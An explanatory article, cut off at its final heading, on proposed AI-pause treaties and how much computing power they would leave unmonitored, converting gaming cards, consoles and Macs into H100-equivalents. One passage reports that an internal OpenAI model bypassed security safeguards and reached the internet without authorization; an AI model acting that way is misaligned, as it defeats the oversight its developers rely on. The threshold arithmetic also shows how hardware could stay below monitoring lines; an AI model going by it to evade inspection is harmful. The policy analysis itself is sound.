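# How much unmonitored computing power an AI pause could allow, and what that means for gaming PCs

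## Why an AI pause would leave some computers unmonitored

An AI pause is an agreement, usually imagined as one between governments, to stop making AI systems more capable for some years. Its supporters worry above all about artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and they want development to stop until somebody knows how to build it safely. The detailed proposals rely mainly on inspectors monitoring the large groups of specialized chips that companies use to train advanced AI, while small groups would go unmonitored. The unmonitored allowance is the amount of computing hardware that a person or organization may hold without registration or inspection. Its size determines whether the agreement would affect the owner of a powerful gaming PC.

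*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty (the "MIRI draft") sets the threshold for monitoring at 16 H100s, a data-center chip that Nvidia released in 2022. An earlier version set it at 8.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked for a slowdown but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) urged a pause in AI research and development "as soon as possible". No allowance for unmonitored computing is in force. International proposals to govern computing "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level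 Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and the EU, California and New York rules described in Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* set up no global authority over frontier AI.

### Training, inference and how to count them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. To train a model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed, for instance to answer a question or write code. Scher and colleagues also count fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model on new material) as training, because it changes the parameters.

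This kind of pause forbids large-scale training but allows most inference, so people can keep using the AI they already have. That works only while no existing model is catastrophically dangerous to run. If one were, authorities would also have to monitor inference and move even small clusters capable of running the model into monitored facilities, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. In his August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that to his knowledge nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. That judgment is now more than a year old, and Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorization. The incident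 was far from catastrophic, but any generous allowance for unmonitored computing depends on existing models being safe to run, so that premise needs rechecking.

Training and inference both consist of arithmetic. The total amount is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s means operations per second, which is a speed. The two units differ the way kilometers differ from kilometers per hour.

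Limiting the speed of a group's computers also limits how much computation the group can do in a given time. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the format the MIRI draft uses as its standard. At that speed, one chip takes about 117 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, above which a training run would need official approval under the draft. The same chip would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, above which training would be illegal, but a hundred chips would take only about 117 days. Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, so they would take longer in this format.

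### What separates a data-center chip from a gaming card

Gaming PCs and AI data centers both use graphics processing units, or GPUs. These chips perform many simple calculations at once, which suits both drawing game scenes and training AI models.

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, while gaming cards sell for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The gap in speed is smaller than those prices suggest. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives the H100 only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If speed were all that mattered, a hobbyist could do a surprising amount with gaming cards.

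Memory and the connections between chips also matter. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which limits how large a model the chip can hold, and gaming cards have a fraction of that. Data-center chips also have fast connections to one another, and Scher explains why large training runs need them. In a common arrangement, each group of, say, 64 chips works through a different portion of the data, and after every step all the groups exchange the changes they have computed for the parameters. If the connections are slow, the exchange takes so long that the whole run becomes very inefficient. Inference needs hardly any traffic between groups, since each group can serve its own users.

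So a thousand gaming PCs in a thousand homes are not equivalent to a data center, even if their combined speed matches that of one. The MIRI draft relies on this distinction. It treats chips as one group if they are in the same place, if they work together on a job, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. It is less clear how long the distinction will hold. Scher himself asked what would happen to limits on links if people got better at training across scattered machines, and the draft would restrict research on that subject.

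### Why the proposals regulate chips

AI progress also depends on data, on algorithms and on the people who devise them. Chips have the advantage that an inspector can find and count them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard form of the argument, which rests on four properties of computing power:

- Large-scale training is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a big building with a heavy power supply.
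- Governments can keep a physical chip out of somebody's hands, which is much harder with data, an algorithm or a trained model.
- Computing power is easy to measure and report.
- A handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

Scher compares the electricity use of one H100 to that of an average home, so a data center with 50,000 of them draws about as much power as a fair-sized town. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make all the logic dies, the part of the chip that does the calculating, though he calls this estimate speculative. If he is roughly right, inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory, which is far easier than looking for them afterwards.

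Another reason is that the proposal limits training computation as a proxy for what a model can do, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They would rather limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training, and afterward it may be too late.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

A limit on the size of a training run caps the FLOP used in training, regardless of how much hardware someone owns. Owning a warehouse full of chips does not break the limit if nothing is trained on them, but training on one modest machine for long enough eventually could.

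The unmonitored allowance limits how much computing hardware someone can hold in one place without monitoring. Limits of this kind specify a speed, in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, and sometimes an amount of memory. Under the MIRI draft, a group of chips above the limit must be in a declared, monitored facility, but the owner may keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely, as cloud-computing customers already do.

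Limiting the world's total hardware would mean capping production or destroying existing chips. Scher and colleagues considered a drastic version in which governments would decommission both the chips and the factories. A country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others that long to react. The researchers chose a more permissive design because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Their draft would let factories keep producing chips as long as inspectors track the output.

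*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international agreements, distinguishes the first two kinds of limit. Four of the proposals give numbers. All four cap the FLOP used in a training run, and three also set a threshold for computing speed.

An allowance of a few H100s would cap each separate holding of computing power but not the total. A million gaming PCs could each be lawful under it, even though by MIRI's rough ratio their combined speed equals that of 100,000 to 330,000 H100s, as much as a very large data center. People who confuse the cap on each holding with a limit on the total may wrongly fear for their own gaming PCs, or wrongly conclude that very little computing power would escape monitoring.

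The pause would limit how much computing power people can hold unmonitored, even though large training runs would already be illegal, because a ban does little when nobody can see the banned activity. Scher and colleagues explain that the limit is meant to make an illegally large run infeasibly slow on any hardware that inspectors are not watching.

### Why the allowance cannot be zero, or very large

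If a pause allowed no unmonitored computing power, inspectors would need access to every computer capable of AI work. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no bright line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and their definition of an AI chip may extend to hardware built for other purposes that can be effectively repurposed. A rule without an exemption would quickly reach game consoles and office workstations. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They object to such monitoring even though they would restrict scientific research and, as a last resort, let states attack data centers.

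Smaller groups of chips are also harder to detect. By one estimate, data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear whether this holds at 1,000 chips, and finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Earlier arms control had similar gaps. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 excluded underground nuclear tests from its ban because the parties could not reliably detect them.

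A generous allowance would fail because it would leave too much computing power unmonitored. If the limit were 1,000 H100s, those chips, running at half their rated 16-bit speed, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. That is the most the MIRI draft permits for a training run. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $31 million, a great deal for a hobbyist but very little for a government or a large company, and neither would have to report them to anyone.

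### Four tests for an allowance

An acceptable line has to fall somewhere between these extremes, and it has to pass four tests.

1. The allowance must be too small for dangerous training. Somebody who uses all of it, for as long as a person might realistically keep going, should not end up with a model of the kind that the pause exists to prevent. Nobody knows how much training that takes. Scher and colleagues respond by aiming low: their ban starts at a third of the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025.

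2. It must be too large to catch ordinary owners. People with gaming PCs are the clearest case, but there are others near the line. A set of 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university lab owns, according to MIRI, so a lower figure would spare the gamer and still bring academics under inspection.

3. It must be enforceable, which means that authorities can find most of the holdings above it. For small data centers Scher called this "unclear". He hopes that most owners would report their chips because most people obey the law, and that whistleblowers and police would turn up many of the rest. A line that only honest people respect would burden them and barely touch anyone planning a secret project.

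4. It must last as long as the pause does. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could run for decades if necessary. Over such a period consumer hardware gets faster, and better methods lower the amount of computation that a given ability requires. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes the general point that a ceiling on training computation does not by itself stop progress, because data and algorithms go on improving underneath it.

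These tests conflict. A lower limit on unmonitored computing power protects better against dangerous training and is likely to stay safe for longer, but it covers more ordinary owners and requires inspectors to find smaller, better-hidden groups of chips.

The test of duration may be the hardest to pass. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers in which the world's computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the point where everyone else stopped, and the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, which is still under three years. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, and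 the example concerns computing power as a whole, not small private holdings.

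## What the main proposals allow

Few published plans for restraining AI give a figure for the hardware that a person could keep without inspection. Those that do start from either eight or 16 H100s. Two plans that use the same number can still treat the same machines differently, because their drafters also have to choose what to measure, which chips count as one holding, and what happens when a holding is too large.

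### Eight H100s, and the case for erring low

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In a reply to a reader's complaint on the book's website, titled *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they confirm that they want such control and say they also want a ban on research. Their rule would make it illegal for an individual to own more than, say, eight unmonitored H100s.

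Yudkowsky and Soares argue that setting the limit too high would lead to everyone's death, while setting it too low would slow a few people's progress on interesting projects. The people affected would be those who could otherwise have bought a ninth chip, and nine H100s cost at least $270,000. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore see no reason for humanity to find out exactly how large a data center can get before it becomes risky.

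This is a good argument for a low limit, but not for eight chips in particular. The same reasoning favors four chips over eight, one over four, and eventually zero, unless we also count the burden on people who own the hardware. That burden is small only while almost nobody owns more than the limit allows. Somewhere between eight H100s and a fraction of one, the limit would start to affect everyone with a good graphics card. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a number at which their claim that few people would be affected is plainly true.

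Their claim about setting the limit too high is easier to dispute. A limit that is somewhat too high leads to extinction only if somebody uses the extra chips to build an AI that nobody can control and the rest of the regime fails to catch them. Someone who thinks this unlikely could still accept a limit of eight H100s, because so few people would lose anything, but would have much less reason to accept a limit of half an H100.

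The website also hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote, this is twice the limit given as clearly safe in the book, but "likely still safe for some time yet". This weaker assurance fits poorly with the advice to err low. The main benefit of the higher figure is that inspectors would have fewer small clusters to find. The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study. They also expect that a real treaty might leave such details to separate documents, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the rules for nuclear inspections.

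### How the MIRI draft measures a cluster

The MIRI draft has the fullest version of the rule. Scher and colleagues base it on the "covered chip cluster", their term for a set of AI chips above the limit. The limit is 16 H100-equivalents at 989 TFLOP/s each, or 15,824 TFLOP/s in total.

Confusingly, 15,824 is also the score of a single H100 on another scale, Total Processing Performance (TPP). The formula is:

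TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Each step counts as two operations, which gives 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. The 16 H100s that the draft allows also perform a combined 15,824 trillion operations per second, but the two figures match only because the number of chips equals the number of bits. Together, the 16 chips have a TPP of 253,184.

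TPP is useful because a chip's speed depends on the format of its numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so the score hardly changes. TPP also excludes "sparse" speeds, which manufacturers quote for calculations that skip zeros and which can double the advertised figure. Without these conventions, the same machine could be above or below the limit depending on which advertised speed someone used.

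The November 2025 version limited only speed. It rounded the H100's speed to 990 TFLOP/s, which put the limit for a cluster at 15,840 TFLOP/s. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that other features of a chip, such as its fast memory, matter for training, but judged them less important than operations per second. The version current in May 2026 adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, 16 times the 80 gigabytes of an H100, and requires monitoring for any cluster that exceeds either limit. The memory limit addresses a concern about training spread over many small sites.

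The new memory limit changes nothing for anyone with 16 ordinary H100s, but it lowers the allowance for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. One version of Nvidia's older A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a rated speed of 312 TFLOP/s. A laboratory could have kept 50 of these unmonitored under the speed limit alone, but could keep only 16 under the memory limit. The H200, a later chip, has the same rated speed as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so its allowance falls from 16 chips to nine. A university that planned around the November text could therefore be well over the new limit without having bought any more chips.

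### Which chips count together

A limit on clusters needs a rule for which machines count as one cluster. Under the MIRI draft, machines count as one cluster if they meet any one of three tests: being in the same place, having fast links between them, or sharing a job. The 25-gigabit threshold for fast links applies to their combined speed, so three 10-gigabit connections between machines would exceed it. The shared-job test has no minimum connection speed, so machines in different cities would form one cluster if they worked on a job together.

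Scher and colleagues give examples of covered clusters. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building qualify because they hold 24 chips in total. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 newer chips in a single rack, also qualifies, as does every supercomputer. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so the competing allowances of eight and 16 chips amount to one and two servers.

The location test is the least precise. The definition does not specify how close together chips must be or mention who owns them. Two unrelated companies renting space in the same building might each own ten H100s and together form a covered cluster. It is unclear whether the drafters intend this. A final treaty would have to settle the question, because office and university buildings often contain chips belonging to many owners.

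### What owners could do below the line, and would have to do above it

Owners below the line would still be barred from linking their chips into a larger cluster, moving them between sites to defeat monitoring, or using them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that they notice anyone assembling a large cluster from loose chips. Scher and colleagues considered requiring formal registration of all such chips and sales. They left this out because they expect few loose chips to remain once inspectors have catalogued the clusters, and because whistleblowers could help expose new clusters.

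The allowance covers only possession, and the limits on training apply to everyone. An owner of two H100 servers could keep them without telling anyone and freely train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. The servers could exceed that threshold if they ran for long enough, but the owner would first have to submit a report with all the code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the US and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an official whitelist.

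The commentary to the draft describes this middle band as requiring "reporting but not approval", which conflicts with the article itself. The treaty on the book's website is more lenient than the draft. Its agency has 30 days to respond, and silence counts as approval unless the agency asks for more time.

The MIRI draft limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for a new model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from running those models, but think it is feasible to prevent large modifications.

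Governments would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every cluster above the threshold and move it into a declared facility. They would register each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, and update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, and owners could not sell salvaged parts without permission.

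Inside the facility, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the owner had described them truthfully. If they still could not rule out prohibited activity, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owner.

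They also discuss introducing these duties in stages. Data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have to comply in the first ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. Small clusters would come later, when inspectors had more capacity. But the delay would give a government planning to cheat more time to hide chips.

### New chips are a harder case than old ones

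The draft is fairly clear for people who already own a small holding of AI chips, but less clear for people who want to buy one. Article VI requires monitors to track all newly produced AI chips until they are installed in declared clusters. Taken literally, this would keep new AI chips out of unmonitored holdings of any size, so the allowance would protect only chips bought before the agreement. Article V also requires 14 days' notice and approval for any planned transfer of AI chips, even of a single chip. Yet the same article has governments watch private sales of small numbers of chips, which would make little sense if such sales could not take place.

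How the proposal treats gaming PCs depends on its definition of an AI chip, which covers specialized chips designed primarily for AI computations and lists GPUs among them. Gaming cards are GPUs, but Nvidia doesn't design them primarily for AI. Scher and colleagues leave the precise boundary to an annex that they have not written. In their commentary, they suggest that inspectors could recognize current AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, a costly type stacked next to the processor, and by their circuits for multiplying matrices. Gaming cards have similar circuits but use a different type of memory. The researchers therefore seem to have data-center products in mind, and a sensible annex would probably leave gaming cards out of the tracking system, although the present text does not guarantee this.

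A gamer in a country outside the agreement could have more trouble buying a graphics card than one in the United States or China, where sales of advanced chips that are not AI chips would remain unrestricted. Member states would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-member countries, and other advanced chips could go there only with authorization and tracking. "Advanced" here means made with a 28-nanometer process or better, which the industry reached more than a decade ago, so the rule would cover every current gaming card.

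### Plan A registers the buyers

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text but is not a co-author, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

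Under the plan, the two governments would tell chip designers and factories to sell AI chips only to licensed customers, and each side would send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through the electricity use of large data centers and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move those chips into licensed data centers that the other side can inspect. Alexander expects the technology for monitoring these centers to take one to two years to prepare.

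The plan allows for some of the world's chips never being found, but he describes no allowance comparable to the 16 H100s in the MIRI draft. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% for a possible secret project. For every million H100-equivalents in the world, that is 15,000, or more than 900 times the MIRI draft's allowance. These chips would be illegal, unlike small holdings under the MIRI draft. The forecasters assume that the other country has hidden them, and calculate that a secret project would take somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

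That estimate is tolerable for Plan A because the plan aims to finish its work within a decade or two. From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together, pausing at about the level of the most gifted humans. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, so they cannot assume that hidden chips will become dangerous too late to matter. Alexander himself warns that agreements like these become impossible once the kind of hardware found in universities is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few such machines.

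Plan A also limits total computing power. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical commentary on the scenario, quotes a passage in which the participating countries hold the production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold growth per year. The American cap for 2032 is five billion H100-equivalents, or about 14 for every person in the country. Most of this hardware would be in monitored zones, but the average per person is close to the most that Scher and colleagues think one person should hold unmonitored. The commentary's author sees "plenty of uncertainty" about how risky such growth would be and expects the caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

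Some critics thought even this went too far, calling the chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares these complaints to Silicon Valley's habit of treating ordinary regulation as something only a world dictatorship could enforce. The comparison is reasonable for rules that bind a few chip companies and their large customers. It would be much weaker for rules that reached into homes, and Plan A does list the growth of consumer hardware as a risk. It includes remedies to use if production heads for about twice its current level.

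### Proposals that limit training or running instead

Several other well-known proposals set different limits. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) proposes a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which an AI system runs. The training cap is a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The speed cap equals the rated 16-bit speed of about 101,000 H100s. Although it uses the same unit as a hardware limit, it applies to each AI system separately, so a company could own more chips than that and spread them over several systems.

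Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a ban on developing AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computation. The treaty would not limit how much computing power anyone can own.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by the Existential Risk Observatory, sets no limit on private holdings of computing power either. Governments would promise in advance to halt unsafe training if their AI safety institutes found that models were coming close to escaping human control. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, covers the tools that would make a pause possible, such as tracking chips through the supply chain. It also gives no numerical limit for private holdings.

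Proposals that cap training but set no allowance for unmonitored computing power give hobbyists no real protection. Officials enforcing the cap would still have to decide which computers to check, and these proposals leave that decision to whoever writes the enforcement rules.

### The American reporting line of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data center, were connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and could together theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

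Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100 chips running at their 16-bit speed. The order did not specify a number format, and about half as many chips would be enough with 8-bit numbers. Measured at 16-bit speed, the order's threshold was roughly 6,300 times as high as the MIRI draft's.

The order also counted chips together only if the cluster met all its conditions at once, whereas under the MIRI draft any one of the three connections between chips is enough. An owner whose cluster exceeded the order's threshold only had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order shows that a government has been willing to set a threshold for computing speed, but it is weak evidence that one would accept a threshold thousands of times lower, with inspectors on site.

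### The lines side by side

The H100 figures for Aguirre and for the executive order use 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Unit | Number | What is counted | Above the line | Consumer devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | H100s | 8 | Chips an individual owns | Unmonitored ownership is illegal | A few people with costly projects lose out |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | H100-equivalents | 16 | Speed of a cluster | Declared, monitored facility | Individuals rarely own this much |
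| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | H100-equivalents | 16 (15,840 TFLOP/s) | Speed of a cluster | Declared, monitored facility | A few old consoles would not cross the line |
| Scher and colleagues, May 2026 | H100-equivalents and gigabytes | 16 (15,824 TFLOP/s) or 1,280 GB | Speed and memory of a cluster | Declared, monitored facility | As in November 2025 |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Licensed buyers and sites | No allowance in Alexander's account | AI chips, new and existing | Sales to licensed customers, audited data centers | Growth flagged as a risk |
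| Aguirre | FLOP and FLOP/s | 10^27 and 10^20 (about 101,000 H100s) | Training and running of an AI system | Prohibited | Far below the speed cap |
| Miotti and Wasil | Computation | An agreed cap | Development of an AI system | Prohibited | No limit on holdings |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Risk of losing control | Judgment of safety institutes | AI models in training | Unsafe training stops | No limit on holdings |
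| PauseAI | None | None | Chips in the supply chain | No line | No limit on holdings |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Operations per second | 10^20 (about 101,000 H100s) | Speed of a cluster in one data center | Report to the government | Far below the line |

The MIRI draft's reassurance about consoles is in its commentary. The definitions and the articles on chips contain no exemption for gaming PCs, consoles or any other consumer product. If a graphics card counts as an AI chip, its owner avoids monitoring only because the total speed and memory of the card and any other chips in the same place stay under the limits.

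## Counting a gaming PC against the allowance

How close a gaming PC comes to those limits depends on which of its advertised speeds is used. It takes 38 RTX 5090s, the top gaming cards in Nvidia's RTX 50 series, to exceed the allowance of 16 H100s. Nvidia's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of AI operations per second, while the MIRI draft puts an H100 at 989 trillion. Dividing the first number by the second makes each card worth 3.4 H100s, which would put five cards over the allowance. That comparison is wrong because the two speeds, though both genuine, are for different kinds of arithmetic.

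### From a data sheet to H100-equivalents

A fair comparison uses TPP, on which an H100 scores 15,824. Scher and colleagues' formula also appears in American export rules. Data sheets generally already count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), so their figures don't need doubling.

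The conversion takes four steps:

1. Find the chip's dense speed in trillions of operations per second, and the bit length of the numbers it applies to.
2. Multiply the two to get the TPP.
3. Divide the TPP by 15,824 to get H100-equivalents of speed.
4. Divide the chip's memory in gigabytes by 80 to get H100-equivalents of memory.

The owner then adds up the results for all the chips in the cluster. If either total is above 16, the MIRI draft requires monitoring.

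The word "dense" in the first step matters because TPP leaves out sparse speeds, which chips reach by skipping zeros. The chipmaker Qualcomm (2025) traces the term to the dense matrix, a table of numbers in which most or all of the entries are in use. Ordinary training involves few zeros that a chip could skip.

Manufacturers often print the sparse speed, which is larger. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, with a footnote that the speed is half as high without sparsity. Comparing a gaming card's dense speed with that figure would make the card look half as powerful relative to the H100 as it is.

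### The RTX 5090 in full

Nvidia's technical description of its Blackwell graphics chips gives the RTX 5090 three main dense speeds, depending on the length of the numbers:

- 16-bit: 419 trillion operations per second, and 419 × 16 = 6,704
- 8-bit: 838 trillion, and 838 × 8 = 6,704
- 4-bit: 1,676 trillion, and 1,676 × 4 = 6,704

The TPP is the same at each precision, which is the reason for using it. Dividing 6,704 by 15,824 gives 0.42 H100-equivalents. The advertised 3,352 is the 4-bit speed doubled for sparsity, so it is eight times the dense 16-bit speed.

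The gaming card's speed also depends on how it stores running totals. To multiply two matrices, a chip adds up long series of products, and it can store each total in 16 bits or 32. Training normally uses 32 because rounding errors build up faster in 16. With 32-bit totals, the RTX 5090's speed at multiplying 16-bit numbers falls by half, to 209.5 trillion operations per second, while Nvidia's preliminary figures for the H100 show the same speed with either size of total. For a typical 16-bit training job, then, the gaming card is equivalent to about 0.21 of an H100.

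The MIRI draft has no rule for which speed an inspector should use when a chip has two for the same bit length, but its wording supports the higher one. The formula depends on the bit length "of the multiply input", meaning the numbers being multiplied, and not on the format of the total. Even if the rule required 32-bit totals, the RTX 5090 would still score 6,704, because it reaches its full 4-bit speed with them.

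The choice could also matter under existing law. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts chips from its controls on advanced chips if they have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centers. An RTX 5090 exceeds that limit with a score of 6,704, but would fall below it if 16-bit inputs and 32-bit totals were used, which give a score of 3,352. The export rule uses the "theoretical peak" speed, which again suggests the higher score.

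The allowance of 16 H100-equivalents equals 37.8 RTX 5090s (15,824 ÷ 419). An owner could therefore have 37 without monitoring, and a 38th would exceed the speed limit. With 32-bit totals, the limit would allow 75.

The memory limit removes most of that uncertainty. Each RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so 40 cards have exactly the 1,280 gigabytes that the current draft permits. The limit is therefore either 37 or 40 cards, depending on how inspectors count the running totals. Under the older version, which limited only speed, it would have been either 37 or 75. An allowance of eight H100s, converted in the same way, would permit 18 cards by speed and 20 by memory.

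Thirty-seven gaming cards would be a poor substitute for 16 H100s. According to Nvidia, the H100's direct links to other chips have a total bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times that of the standard PCI Express connection that gaming cards use. The H100 also reads its own memory nearly twice as fast as an RTX 5090. TPP doesn't account for either difference, so it overstates what a group of gaming cards can do together and makes the limit stricter for their owners than it looks.

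Gaming cards are a cheaper way than H100s to reach the allowance. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. At that price, 37 cards would cost about $74,000, against roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s. The computers to hold them would cost extra, and the cards alone would draw about 21 kilowatts, as much as ten or more electric heaters. Still, gaming cards weaken Scher and colleagues' argument that individuals rarely own so much computing power because it costs about $500,000. Very few people own 37 of these cards, but a small business could buy them for much less than $500,000.

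### Other machines on sale

Few gamers have an RTX 5090. The most common graphics card in the July 2026 survey by Steam, the online game store, was the RTX 3060, with a share of nearly 4%, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). Desktop and laptop versions of the RTX 4060 followed. The RTX 5070 better represents a good gaming PC bought new. It had entered the top ten by November 2025, with 2.23% of surveyed users, according to HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* (2025).

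Laptops are harder to rate because the same chip runs at different speeds depending on how much power the laptop supplies. The *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, a third-party database, lists the laptop RTX 5090's sparse 4-bit speed as 1,400 trillion operations per second at 95 watts and 1,800 trillion at 150 watts. Halving those speeds and multiplying by four bits gives 0.18 and 0.23 H100-equivalents. The laptop version uses the smaller chip found in the desktop RTX 5080, and even at 150 watts it is only about half as fast as the desktop RTX 5090.

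Sony rates the PlayStation 5 Pro at 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia rates its DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, at 1,000 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second. That makes it slower than a good gaming card, but it has 128 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as an RTX 5090.

The Mac figure is the least certain. tzakharko tested an iPhone 17 and estimated, in *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, that Apple's M5 Max would perform about 18 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which would give it a TPP of 576. The estimate covers only the chip's general graphics circuits, not its separate circuits for matrix arithmetic, so the chip's true TPP must be higher.

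The last two columns show how many of each device an owner could keep under the MIRI draft's speed and memory limits. They use the higher speed for Nvidia's gaming cards and assume that memory shared with the rest of the computer counts in full.

| Device | TPP | H100-equivalents of speed | Memory | Allowed by speed | Allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, top gaming card | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 GB | 37 | 40 |
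| RTX 5080, high-end gaming card | 3,602 | 0.23 | 16 GB | 70 | 80 |
| RTX 5070, ordinary new gaming card | 1,976 | 0.12 | 12 GB | 128 | 106 |
| Laptop with RTX 5090, 150 watts | 3,600 | 0.23 | 24 GB | 70 | 53 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 2,400 | 0.15 | 16 GB | 105 | 80 |
| DGX Spark, desktop AI machine | 2,000 | 0.13 | 128 GB | 126 | 10 |
| Mac with M5 Max and 128 GB | At least 576 | At least 0.04 | 128 GB | At most 439 | 10 |

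The lower of the two numbers applies. An H100 has about 81 gigabytes of memory for every 1,000 TFLOP/s of 16-bit speed, and any device with a higher ratio reaches the memory limit first. This is true of every device in the table except the RTX 5090 and the RTX 5080, and they would also reach the memory limit first if the totals used 32-bit speed.

Scher and colleagues say that nobody would exceed their limit by accident with a few old game consoles. Based on the table, it would take 81 current ones. Sony also lets its console run only approved software, so an inspector might well decide that it isn't an AI chip.

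### The dispute over consumer processors

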